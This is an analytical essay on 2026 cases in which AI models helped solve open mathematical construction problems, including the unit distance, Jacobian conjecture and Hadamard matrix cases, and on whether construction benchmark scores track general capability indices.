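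Problems without partial credit may be harder for such programs. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) collects 29 open problems that ask for a simple rule to explain a pattern exactly. One concerns staircase-shaped paths, each with two numbers called its "area" and its "bounce". There are as many paths with area 3 and bounce 5 as with area 5 and bounce 3, and the same holds for any pair of values. Mathematicians can prove this by algebra, but for decades they have looked for an explicit rule that turns each path into its partner. A rule that works for most paths may be based on the wrong idea, so improving it step by step may not produce a correct one. Cainelli and colleagues report that an earlier team used OpenEvolve on three problems about such paths. OpenEvolve recovered one known rule but did not solve the open problem.

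One failure by one program is weak evidence, because a stronger language model in the same program might have succeeded. Georgiev and colleagues propose a more systematic test: running AlphaEvolve on large classes of problems and labeling those it fails to solve "AlphaEvolve-hard". The label would help interpret a general-purpose model's successes, but it would need regular updating, because each improvement in the search programs would remove some problems from the list.

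## How general-purpose models solved open construction problems

A search program like AlphaEvolve can't start until someone has written a program to score its attempts, whereas a general-purpose model can start from the question itself. Between March and August 2026, general-purpose models had a part in solving five open problems that ask for a construction:

| What the problem asks for | Solved | Models | What people did |
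|---|---|---|---|
| Large hypergraphs without a certain pattern | March | GPT-5.4 Pro | Prompted the model and checked the answer |
| Points in the plane with many pairs at distance 1 | May | An unreleased OpenAI model | Chose the problem, checked the proof and later simplified it |
| A counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | July | Claude Fable 5 | Suggested the question and announced the answer; any further role is unclear |
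| A Hadamard matrix of order 668 | August | Claude | Three people worked with it and announced the matrix without a method |
| A polynomial for the group M₂₃ | August | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | Six mathematicians ran the project |

### The hypergraph problem

The first problem that AI solved on FrontierMath: Open Problems concerns hypergraphs. A hypergraph is a set of points together with some groups of those points. The aim is to construct one with as many points as possible under two conditions. Every point must belong to at least one group, and whichever groups are selected, at most n points may belong to exactly one of them. For n = 2, three points are possible, with the groups {1, 2} and {1, 3}. Selecting one group gives two such points. Selecting both also gives two, points 2 and 3, because point 1 belongs to both groups.

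Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* requires a program that beats the best published formula by a constant factor, with the improvement already visible at n = 15, where the formula gives 43 points. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got the first solution from GPT-5.4 Pro. Will Brian, who contributed the problem, confirmed the solution and called it exciting. He had wondered whether the same approach might work, but "it seemed hard to work out". The model's contribution was therefore to find the approach independently and make it work.

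One reader of Epoch AI's newsletter compared the case to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from its questioner. On this view, Barreto and Price's prompts had steered the model to the answer. Epoch AI then gave the problem to six other models in its standard test setup, four times each. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solved it twice and Opus 4.6 solved it once, so skilful prompting can't be the main explanation. GPT-5.2, Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 never solved it. A model with a 25% chance of success on each attempt would fail all four about 32% of the time, but three such models would fail all twelve only about 3% of the time, so the newer models probably were better at this problem. Epoch AI did not check whether the models could also prove that their constructions work for every n.

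The main weakness of this case is the problem's limited importance. Human direction and unusual computing power don't weaken the case much. In July 2026 Epoch removed the problem from the benchmark because it fell below the minimum standard of notability, and said that this would have been true whatever the AI solution contained. Brian, however, finds the problem very interesting.

### The unit distance problem

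The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs, among n points in the plane, that can be exactly distance 1 apart. A square grid with spacing 1 gives about 2n pairs. In 1946 Paul Erdős found that a grid gives more if one counts pairs at a longer distance and then shrinks the grid. On a grid with whole-number coordinates, two points are at distance 5 if they are 5 apart along a row or column, or if they differ by 3 in one direction and 4 in the other. A point well inside the grid therefore has 12 others at distance 5. Shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns all those distances into 1.

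Some distances give many more neighbours:

| Squared distance | Prime factors | Neighbours at that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 8 |
| 65 | 5 × 13 | 16 |
| 1,105 | 5 × 13 × 17 | 32 |
| 32,045 | 5 × 13 × 17 × 29 | 64 |

Each new prime doubles the number of neighbours. The grid point (a, b) corresponds to the number a + bi, where i² = −1. In this number system 5 factors as (2 + i)(2 − i), and 13, 17 and 29 also split into two factors. Choosing one factor from each pair produces the different directions. But the primes keep getting larger, so the grid has to grow much faster than the number of neighbours. Erdős's construction gives n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs of neighbours, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no construction could avoid this.

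OpenAI's model found one that does by keeping the primes fixed and changing the number system. In a larger system, each number has f coordinates, each of which is a point in the plane. A single well-chosen prime splits into f pairs of factors, so the number of available directions can grow exponentially with f. The construction uses steps that have length 1 in every coordinate. Plotting only the first coordinate of each number therefore gives an ordinary set of points in the plane, and the steps still have length 1.

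Suppose, with invented numbers, that this gives 100^f points and 110^f pairs at distance 1. For f = 10 there are about 2.6 pairs per point, and for f = 100 there are about 13,800. Since 110 is roughly 100^1.02, n points give about n^1.02 pairs, and the extra 0.02 does not shrink as n grows. The real exponent is smaller. OpenAI reports that the mathematician Will Sawin has refined the argument to give 1.014.

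The argument requires infinitely many larger number systems whose numbers do not spread out too quickly as f increases. Number theorists already knew how to build these using a theorem of Golod and Shafarevich.

In the companion paper by Alon and colleagues, Sawin explains why an expert who thought of using other number systems might still have missed the construction. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one number system and take more of its points. Every system then gives the same bound as Erdős's, so nothing suggests that the choice of system matters. The bound improves only if one keeps the region the same size and lets f grow. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using families of number systems in which f stayed bounded. He had thought of letting f grow, but calls that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

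Human direction does little to weaken this result. OpenAI gave the model a collection of Erdős problems, and according to Alon and colleagues it produced the mathematics of the proof in one attempt. People then used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to improve the presentation. The original argument used several primes and a more delicate tower of number systems, but Sawin noticed that one prime is enough, and the mathematicians simplified it. The role of computing power is harder to judge, because OpenAI's announcement does not say how many Erdős problems were in the collection. OpenAI does say it later measured how often its models solve the problem with different amounts of computing.

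### The Jacobian conjecture

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture is short enough to print. The conjecture concerns maps that take several numbers and return the same number of outputs, each given by a polynomial. It gives a condition under which such a map should be reversible, so that the outputs determine the inputs. With one variable, x² isn't reversible, because 3 and −3 both give 9. Its slope, 2x, is zero at x = 0, where the graph turns round. With more variables, a quantity called the Jacobian determinant plays the part of the slope. If it is never zero, the map doesn't merge points that are close enough together. The conjecture said that a polynomial map of this kind can't merge distant points either. (The variables may be complex numbers, in which case a polynomial determinant that is never zero must be constant.)

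On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, announced a map that takes (x, y, z) to these three outputs:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, so it satisfies the conjecture's condition. Yet it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check this by hand. For the second point, for example, the third output is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the map with the proof checker Isabelle, and others posted a check in Lean on the day of the announcement. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions, but the two-dimensional case is still open (Monash Lens, *‘hello there the jacobian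 conjecture is false thanx’*).

The formula doesn't show why it works, but Terence Tao explains the idea in a post on his blog What's new, *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Multiplying a linear expression L = as + bt by a quadratic one Q = cs² + dst + et² gives a cubic. Different pairs (L, Q) can give the same cubic. For instance, s²t − t³/4 equals t(s − t/2)(s + t/2), and any of those three factors could have been L, so three different pairs have this product.

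Multiplication doesn't merge pairs that are close together if L shares no factor with Q. A slight change to the cubic moves its factors only slightly, so one can still tell which of them was L. Multiplication is therefore reversible near any such pair but not overall, which the conjecture ruled out.

The dimensions still have to match, because L and Q have five coefficients between them and a cubic has four. Two conditions make them match. The first is that the resultant of L and Q, which is zero when they share a factor, equals 1. This also rules out doubling L and halving Q, which would give the same cubic. The second is that the cubic's s²t coefficient equals 1. Together, the conditions leave three dimensions for L and Q and three free coefficients in the cubic.

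The allowed pairs form a curved three-dimensional set, however, while the conjecture is about ordinary flat space. Most such sets can't be flattened by polynomial formulas, but this one can. Tao calls this a miracle and has no completely satisfactory geometric explanation for it. Flattening the set turns multiplication into Alpöge's map, apart from trivial changes of variable. The three points that the map merges are the three ways to factor s²t − t³/4:

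| Point (x, y, z) | L | Q |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, −1/4) | t | s² − t²/4 |
| (1, −3/2, 13/2) | s − t/2 | st + t²/2 |
| (−1, 3/2, 13/2) | −s − t/2 | −st + t²/2 |

Tao thinks brute force was very unlikely to find this map. Three polynomials of degree seven in three variables have 360 coefficients in total, while the determinant could have about 1,300 non-constant terms, all of which must vanish. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay on Bruce Schneier's website, suggests that the AI combined a learned intuition with extensive computer search. Both could be right if the search covered a small, well-chosen family of maps. Once someone has the idea of multiplying L and Q, very little searching remains, because Tao shows that, up to symmetry, only three kinds of condition on the cubic's coefficients need to be tried, and one of them works. The difficult part was thinking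 of that family or reaching the formula in some other way, and the geometric explanation came only after the announcement.

Ramos and colleagues report that the announcement credits another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the map. That doesn't establish how much anyone steered the model. Multiplying polynomials and computing resultants are classical algebra, but these operations can be combined in a great many ways. If Claude found this combination with little help, the result is strong evidence that it can choose a promising direction in mathematics. Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude, so a full record of the model's attempts would be stronger evidence than the credit line.

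### The Hadamard matrix

Three weeks later Alpöge posted a Hadamard matrix of order 668 on X. A matrix of this size has 446,224 entries, so checking every possible one is infeasible. According to Nechita, he also announced matrices for every other missing order up to 2000, and described the work as "weekend fun" with two other people and Claude. The additional matrices suggest a method that works repeatedly, not just one lucky find.

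Nechita easily checked the matrix of order 668 on his phone, but he complained that nobody had explained how the team found it. He guessed that they used some mixture of new ideas, a very strong model, a lot of computing power and software that kept improving a candidate until it became an exact Hadamard matrix. If the result came mainly from the computing power and the software, this was an AlphaEvolve-style search with a better model, and a narrower program might also have found the matrix.

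Epoch AI provisionally marked the problem as solved by AI on 12 August and said it would change the label if the team reported that people had contributed significantly to the main mathematical ideas. The evidence available in August could not rule out either computing power or human direction as the main explanation for the result, so this matrix is much weaker evidence about Claude than the unit distance proof is about OpenAI's model.

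### The M₂₃ polynomial

The M₂₃ polynomial is the reverse case, because people clearly led the work and have explained the mathematics in full. M₂₃ has 10,200,960 elements and is one of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to none of the infinite families of finite simple groups. Between 1984 and 1989, mathematicians found suitable polynomials for the other 25. For M₂₃ they had found only polynomials whose coefficients involve irrational numbers such as √−23 or √−7.

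The standard approach looks for certain curves associated with the group. A calculation with the group shows how many curves of each type exist. If there is exactly one, its equation can be written using only rational numbers, because there is no other curve of its type that an algebraic symmetry could swap it with. That equation then gives the polynomial. For M₂₃, Huang and colleagues found that no type they considered has exactly one curve, so the standard approach fails. They turned to the type with the fewest curves, which has seven.

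The algebraic symmetries leave one of the seven curves fixed, which allows it to have a rational equation. One would expect them to mix all seven. The team writes that this happens "miraculously" and has no conceptual explanation for it. They found it by computing the curves numerically, using an existing algorithm by Klug, Musty and colleagues, and identifying the exact numbers from their decimal approximations. They then verified the resulting polynomial with conventional algebra software.

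An existing algorithm solved the problem once someone applied it to the right type of curve. Epoch AI's contributor estimated that five to ten mathematicians had seriously attempted the problem, so it was difficult, but the difficulty seems to have been largely in deciding to do a long calculation that looked likely to fail. A model that keeps working through long, unpromising calculations could be good at such problems without having unusual insight.

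Huang and colleagues used the AI models to search the literature, write code, test hypotheses, rule out other approaches, devise computational strategies and check results. They began at a workshop at the end of May and dated their paper 8 August, about ten weeks later. Epoch AI's contributor had guessed that one expert would need three to twelve months, so this isn't obviously fast for six mathematicians with AI. One author saw no sharp line between the human and AI reasoning, and another wrote that people had clearly made "some of the most important decisions". Epoch AI relied on these statements when it credited the solution to humans in August. The models were useful in many parts of the research project, but the result is little evidence of whether they could have run it.

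### How many problems AI has solved

All five cases are successes, so they can't show how often models fail. Epoch AI hopes that FrontierMath: Open Problems will provide "something of a 'denominator'" for AI's contributions to mathematics. The unit distance and Jacobian results are not on its list of solved problems. Its record by mid-September 2026 included these changes:

| Problem | Tier, where known | What happened |
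|---|---|---|
| Hypergraphs | Moderately interesting | Solved by AI in March; removed in July as not notable enough |
| Another problem from the pilot | | Removed in March because no solution would merit publication; an AI had produced one |
| M₂₃ polynomial | Major advance | Credited to humans on 11 August |
| Hadamard matrix of order 668 | | Provisionally credited to AI on 12 August |
| Stretched Littlewood–Richardson coefficients | | Removed because any counterexample might be too large to check |

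Another problem, in the "solid result" tier, asks for an explicit description of a group called the 2-adic absolute Galois group. David Turturean said in July that he had solved it, working mainly with GPT-5.6 Pro. He completed a full proof with David Roe, who had proposed the problem. Roe had expected it to be difficult mainly because the answer would be messy.

Epoch AI's change log doesn't include a success rate for these problems. Calculating a score such as "AI has solved 10% of the major advances" would require the number of solved and unsolved problems in each tier, which the log doesn't give. It would also require knowing which problems Epoch updated when it introduced its "human + AI" label on 16 September, but Epoch said only that it had updated "several".

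It would also depend on how Epoch labels solutions. Epoch credited M₂₃ to humans under the rules in force in August. Under the September rules, it could count as "human + AI" if Epoch judged AI to have been instrumental. Epoch suggests counting such problems as AI solutions in analyses that allow only two categories. M₂₃ could therefore move from the human category to the AI category without any new evidence about how the team found the polynomial.

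Removing problems from the list can also distort the record. Epoch withdrew the hypergraph problem for reasons unrelated to its solution, but people tend to look more closely at a problem after someone has solved it. If Epoch is more likely to discard a dull problem once it has been solved, the remaining list will make AI look weaker than it is. Private attempts can make AI look stronger, because OpenAI has bought access to the verifiers and can test its models on the problems as often as it likes, then announce only the successes. Since June, Epoch has also stopped showing failed AI attempts on its website, which makes it harder to tell which problems models have tried repeatedly and which they have barely attempted.

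The closest thing to a clear success rate comes from a different benchmark, in which Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems 68 open Erdős problems and a budget of $300 per problem. Bloom had chosen the problems from 652 for their interest and difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). The benchmark requires a formal proof in Lean, so a model could have the right idea but fail to formalise it. Even so, given this low score from one of the strongest models, it would be unwise to infer from a few famous successes that models can now solve most problems of this kind.

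### Recombination or new technique

In July 2026 Epoch AI wrote that even the most impressive AI contributions to mathematics had consisted of applying known techniques. The unit distance proof supports this if one takes it apart. Alon and colleagues trace most of its ingredients to earlier work:

| Ingredient | Earlier use |
|---|---|
| Treating grid points as numbers | Erdős's construction of 1946 |
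| A counting argument that produces numbers with the required lengths | Ellenberg and Venkatesh, who needed only one such number |
| Endless towers of number systems in which chosen primes split | Golod and Shafarevich; later Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna |
| High-dimensional grids made from such towers | Error-correcting codes and sphere packing |
| Letting the number system grow in order to place points in the plane | None for this problem |

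Only the last row, a decision about how to use the others, is new. Melanie Matchett Wood objects that the model's paper doesn't properly cite the related work. If a person had left out those citations, mathematicians would assume that the person had found the ideas independently. They can't assume that about a model, which is in some sense "familiar" with all the previous literature.

Arul Shankar nevertheless concludes from the same proof that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through. His disagreement with Epoch is smaller than it sounds. Shankar calls the proof a generalisation of Erdős's construction, and Bloom, who also stresses the use of existing ideas, lists several unlikely decisions a person would have had to make to find it. They agree on what the model did but differ on whether an unexpected combination of known methods counts as an original idea.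 Much human mathematics raises the same question.

Some people have made stronger claims about an earlier result. In spring 2026 Price gave GPT-5.4 Pro Erdős problem #1196, a question about sets of whole numbers that had been open for 60 years. The solution was a proof, so it is weaker evidence about skill at constructions. Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026) reports that the model abandoned the starting point mathematicians had always used and found a proof of less than a page. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*, Tao commented that the work revealed a previously undescribed connection between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of Markov processes. He thought this would be a meaningful contribution well beyond the problem itself. Connecting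 two existing theories is more than a routine application of either, but it still links things that were already known, and the result was already public when Epoch made its statement in July.

By contrast, the August essay on Schneier's website calls choosing the right direction and recognising unexpected connections "forms of creativity", but says that AI hasn't yet developed a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. None of the five constructions has been shown to be an exception. The M₂₃ team used an existing algorithm, the Jacobian map is based on classical algebra, and nobody has published enough about the Hadamard matrices to support a claim either way.

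One way to recognise a new technique is to see whether it solves other problems. Sawin tried to extend the unit distance method to the two most closely related problems, which are counting the different distances among points in the plane and the unit distance problem in three dimensions, but he found serious obstacles to both. Bloom says the result shows that number theory is more useful for such problems than mathematicians had suspected, but that it provides none of the new geometric tools that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would probably have required.

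Before he saw the solution, Tim Gowers misunderstood a call from OpenAI and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent that evening adjusting to the thought that mathematicians might soon be finished. The next morning he was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky. After reading the solution, he did not claim that the model had found it this way. He would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation, and he expects AI to soon solve many problems that will be hard to dismiss as easier than they looked.

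The unit distance construction recombined known techniques, but finding it took more than a narrow skill, because a system had to know two distant fields and judge which parts of one would help with the other. It also helped that most people who worked on Erdős's conjecture were trying to prove it, and few knew the relevant number theory. Daniel Litt points out that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from running models through whole lists of problems and solving some of them, whereas a mathematician chooses a few questions and tries to understand them deeply. A model used this way will do best on problems that experts have neglected or approached in the wrong way. Litt thinks well-known open problems have rarely had short, clever solutions, though he suspects mathematicians are about to learn of quite a few more.

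## Whether construction scores rise with other scores

The solutions in the previous section show models at their best. The correlation claim is that models that do better on constructions also tend to do better elsewhere. Testing it requires scores from weak models as well as strong ones.

### Scores on *The Endless Exam*

In September 2026 Zhang tested nine language models on 69 problems from fourteen families, including cap sets, codes, graphs, matrix multiplication and arrangements of points. As far as Zhang knows, nobody has established the best possible answer to any of them. A valid answer's relative quality is its value divided by a reference value, as for the grid sets in the first section, with the division reversed when smaller values are better.

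One problem is to find the largest network in which every point has at most four links and can reach every other point in at most five steps. The published record has 364 points. GPT-6 Astra submitted a network of 203 points, which scored 203/364, or 0.56. A covering problem is to choose as few groups of six as possible from a set of 24 so that every triple is in at least one group. The record is 116 groups, and Astra's 117 scored 116/117, or 0.99.

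The overall score is the average relative quality multiplied by 100, counting invalid answers as zero. The reference is the best published result for 30 problems. For the other 39, it comes from Zhang's own baseline programs, which may fall short of the best constructions in the literature. A model can score above 100 by beating enough of the references.

In the main test, models had no tools, one attempt per problem and a limit of 128,000 output tokens. Zhang tried some models at two levels of reasoning effort, and the table gives each model's better result:

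| Model | Overall score | Average on 30 published frontiers | Average on 39 baselines | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 7.55 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 38% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.52 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 43% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.18 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 52% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.85 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 68% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38.07 | 0.31 | 0.44 | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 44.90 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 75% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.81 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 83% |
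| Claude Fable 5.1 | 71.90 | 0.59 | 0.82 | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.90 | 0.76 | 1.04 | 100% |

The scores depend on token limits as well as mathematical skill. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 71.90 at medium effort but only 43.73 at high effort, because 32 of its 69 high-effort responses ran out of tokens. Small gaps, such as the one between Luna and Qwen3.8-27B, are unreliable because each model attempted each problem only once per setting.

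The large gaps are consistent across very different problems. Astra outscored Luna in all fourteen families, and it outscored Opus 5.5 in twelve and tied in one. The order would probably change more often if each family needed its own unrelated trick. This suggests something like a general skill, at least within constructions, although part of it may be the ability to write out a long answer without mistakes. Luna gave no valid answer to 22 of the problems.

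### What tools change

Zhang also tested three of the models with code execution and web search, allowing two hours per problem:

| Model, at high effort | Without tools | With tools | Published frontiers matched with tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.90 | 143.16 | 29 of 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.85 | 119.35 | 23 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.81 | 180.06 | 23 of 30 |

Astra's score is 2.6 times Luna's without tools and only 1.2 times Luna's with them. Luna with tools also beats every model without them.

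A model with web access can look up a published construction and submit it. None of the three models beat any published record, but their averages on those 30 problems all rose to between 0.96 and 1.00. If a weaker model can copy the record, the problem no longer separates it from a stronger one. Lookup may not explain all of the improvement, since Zhang also let the models run searches and removed the limit on their total output. Zhang made all three changes at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

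Opus 5.5's lead depends heavily on one problem, which asks for strings of 64 symbols such that any three strings have three different symbols at some position. The models described their strings with a table of numbers, and each extra row triples the number of strings. The baseline has 9 rows, Astra found 11 and Opus 5.5 found 12, which gives Astra a relative quality of 9 and Opus 5.5 a relative quality of 27. Opus 5.5's one additional row accounts for 26 of the 37 points in its overall lead. If this problem and the ten about avoiding small triangles are excluded, Astra is slightly ahead on the remaining 58.

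### Comparing the scores with a general index

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines results from many benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. It revises the index often, and scores from different versions are not comparable. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 53 in August 2026, according to figures quoted by Willison (2026), but the same release scores only 36 on version 4.3 of the index.

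Comparisons within a version are safer, and they can still be joined into a single order. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.5 small models* (2026) gives scores for two of Zhang's models, and Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) adds a third a few weeks later. Willison's post covers two more, and the version 4.3 announcement another two. Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* places Claude Opus 5.5 above Astra. In this table, rank 1 is the lowest and tied models share a rank:

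| Model | Index score | Index rank | Construction score | Construction rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 27 (March) | 1 | 7.55 | 1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 (March) | 2 | 14.52 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 42 (April) | 3 | 16.18 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52 (August) | 4.5 | 34.85 | 4 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 52 (August) | 4.5 | 38.07 | 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 53 (version 4.3) | 6.5 | 71.90 | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 (version 4.3) | 6.5 | 91.90 | 8 |
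| Claude Opus 5.5 | Above Astra | 8 | 69.81 | 6 |

The joined order assumes that the index did not change between March and April, and that Qwen3.8-27B is stronger than Qwen3.5-27B, an earlier model of the same size. Luna and Qwen3.8-27B were a point behind DeepSeek V4 Pro in August, and DeepSeek V4 Pro is 17 points behind Astra and Fable 5.1 on version 4.3, so it seems safe to rank Astra and Fable 5.1 higher. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash is not in any of these comparisons, which leaves eight models.

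A rank correlation of 1 means that two orders are identical, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other. For these eight models it is 0.92, which fits the claim that construction scores rise with other scores well. But with so few models, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.6 to nearly 1 even if the models were independent, and four of them belong to the same Qwen series.

Most of the agreement comes from the difference between small models and the best ones. Among the top three, the correlation is −0.87, because Opus 5.5 is first on the index and last on constructions. With so few models this could easily be luck, since a random order would put Opus 5.5 last one time in three. The correlation also depends on the test conditions. Fable 5.1 scored lower on constructions at high effort than at medium effort, and using its high-effort score instead makes the correlation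 among the top three zero. With tools, Opus 5.5 beats Astra on constructions as well as on the index. The data therefore support the claim that much stronger general models are much better at constructions, but they can't show whether the best constructor among the leading models is also the most capable overall.

### A second check with HorizonMath

HorizonMath, a benchmark Wang and colleagues designed to resist standard algorithms, allows another small comparison. It has 113 problems, ten of which people have already solved. Most of the 113 ask for an exact formula for a number known only approximately. Constructions are the second largest group, so the benchmark is only partly a test of constructions.

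Four of its models have index scores that seem to be on the same scale. Artificial Analysis (2026) published two of them in June, and Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) gave the other two in July. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 56 in both months, which suggests that the scale had not changed.

| Model | Index score | HorizonMath problems solved | Of these, open problems |
|---|---|---|---|
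| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 13 | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 57 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 44 | 3 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 43 | 1 | 0 |

The rank correlation between the index and the number of problems solved is 0.95. With four models, a correlation this high would occur by chance about one time in twelve, so it is only weak evidence that the two rise together.

The numbers are more informative than the ranks. Kimi K3 is two points behind GPT-5.6 Sol on the index but solved fewer than a quarter as many problems. It is 13 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro but solved the same number. Index scores would have poorly predicted which model could solve open problems. The test conditions may explain part of this, since Wang and colleagues limited the open-weight models, including both Kimi models and DeepSeek, to 128,000 tokens.

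### One factor behind many scores

Researchers have much more data on other benchmarks. Epoch AI compared 17 of them in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on a mathematics test therefore predicts its rank in coding nearly as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test.

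Principal component analysis measures how far a single combined score can account for such a pattern. It works as follows:

1. Put the benchmarks on a common scale, usually by subtracting each benchmark's average and dividing by its standard deviation.
2. Find the weighted sum of benchmark scores on which the models differ most. This is the first component.
3. Find the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining differences and is uncorrelated with the first. This is the second component, and later components follow in the same way.

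For two benchmarks with a positive correlation r, the first component is their sum and the second is their difference. The first accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the total variance (the spread in the models' scores). That share is 90% if r is 0.8, but it is still 50% if the benchmarks are unrelated, because there are only two components. For K benchmarks that all have correlation r with one another, the share is (1 + (K − 1)r)/K. With 40 unrelated benchmarks and plenty of models, each component would account for only 2.5% of the variance, so a component that accounted for half would be striking.

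In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham ran this analysis on the data behind Epoch's Capabilities Index, which then combined 39 benchmarks. He reports that the first component accounts for about half the variance. Its main weights are all positive and fairly similar, from 0.30 for a set of hard science questions to 0.19 for FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of the original FrontierMath. Scores on advanced mathematics therefore rise with the common factor, though somewhat less strongly than scores on the other benchmarks he lists. These mathematics problems have known answers, so the result is only indirect evidence about open constructions.

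The second component was barely distinguishable from noise. Models scored high on it if they were good at tasks such as operating a computer and relatively bad at vision and FrontierMath Tier 4. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, so Burnham named the component "Claudiness". This pattern may already be out of date, since Claude had a part in three of the five constructions described in the previous section.

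Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compares this common factor with g, the "general intelligence" that psychologists infer because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in scores. Krakauer found that it accounted for 90% for 19 language models on five benchmarks, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.88 between benchmarks.

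The factor seems to have weakened over time. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92% of the variance among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among those from September 2024 onward, when models trained for long reasoning began to appear. Krakauer suggests that an emerging second factor separated problems that need a long search from those that depend on broad recall. If so, construction scores might be becoming less correlated with general scores, since constructions need search. But the last group has only four models, too few to confirm this. By then, models were also scoring close to the maximum on several of the benchmarks. The remaining differences between them were small and partly due to chance, which would weaken the correlations even without a second factor.

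Other studies differ on how many factors there are. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts two 2023 studies, one that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found only one. It argues that the number depends on which tests and models the researchers include.

### Why scores might rise together

Benchmark scores can share a common factor without depending on a common ability. Burnham describes two worlds that would produce much the same scores. In the "deep" world, a single ability underlies superficially unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do many things. If constructions belong to the deep world, a jump in construction scores is a sign that other abilities have improved or are about to, whereas in the contingent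 world it may only mean that a developer trained its model on constructions.

Burnham takes Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world. Anthropic had concentrated on coding and other multi-step tasks, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect. He suggests a better test would be to find an unusual benchmark that developers have not trained for and see whether scores on it follow the common factor. *The Endless Exam* partly fits, because its selection of problems was new in September 2026. But cap sets and Schur colourings are classic problems that developers could easily have used in training.

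Krakauer gives three further reasons for caution, all of which apply to construction scores. Developers train their models on much of the same text, and they optimise for well-known benchmarks. Models also improve over time, so a sample of old and new ones will show a correlation between almost any two tests. Epoch makes this last point about its own figures, some of which compare models released from 2019 to 2025.

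An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that three old models score (1, 3), (2, 2) and (3, 1), with constructions first and other work second, and three new models score (7, 9), (8, 8) and (9, 7). Within each generation, the better a model is at constructions, the worse it is at other work, and the correlation is −1. For all six models together it is 0.86. Despite this high overall correlation, someone who chose the new model with the best construction score would get the one that is worst of the three at other work.

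The eight models in the comparison with the Intelligence Index show a similar pattern, although their scores vary because of size as well as age. A model with more parameters and more training is usually better at both constructions and other tasks. A construction score is therefore a reasonable indicator of how large and modern a language model is, but the comparison doesn't establish whether construction skill is more closely connected to the other abilities.

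### Which systems belong in the comparison

All of these correlations are for language models, and including other kinds of systems could change them. Suppose five language models score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on constructions, and each model's score on general tasks equals its construction score. The correlation is 1. If we add two search programs that score 5 and 6 on constructions but 0 on general tasks because they can do nothing else, the correlation falls to about −0.03.

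Zhang's baseline programs are real systems of this kind. On the 39 problems where they supply the reference, their average relative quality is 1 by definition. Among models without tools, only Astra did better, scoring 1.04, and the next best scored 0.82. A person wrote a separate program for each family, and none of these programs can do anything else. The baselines can be much weaker on problems with published frontiers. When each point has four links, the baseline program's network has 61 points, compared with 203 for Astra's and 364 for the record.

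Someone choosing between two general-purpose models can ignore such programs, but someone who knows only that "an AI" has found a new construction has to consider them. Systems such as AlphaEvolve, which would have high construction scores, are harder to place because it isn't obvious whether their general score should be that of the language model inside or of the whole system.

### How training can break the correlation

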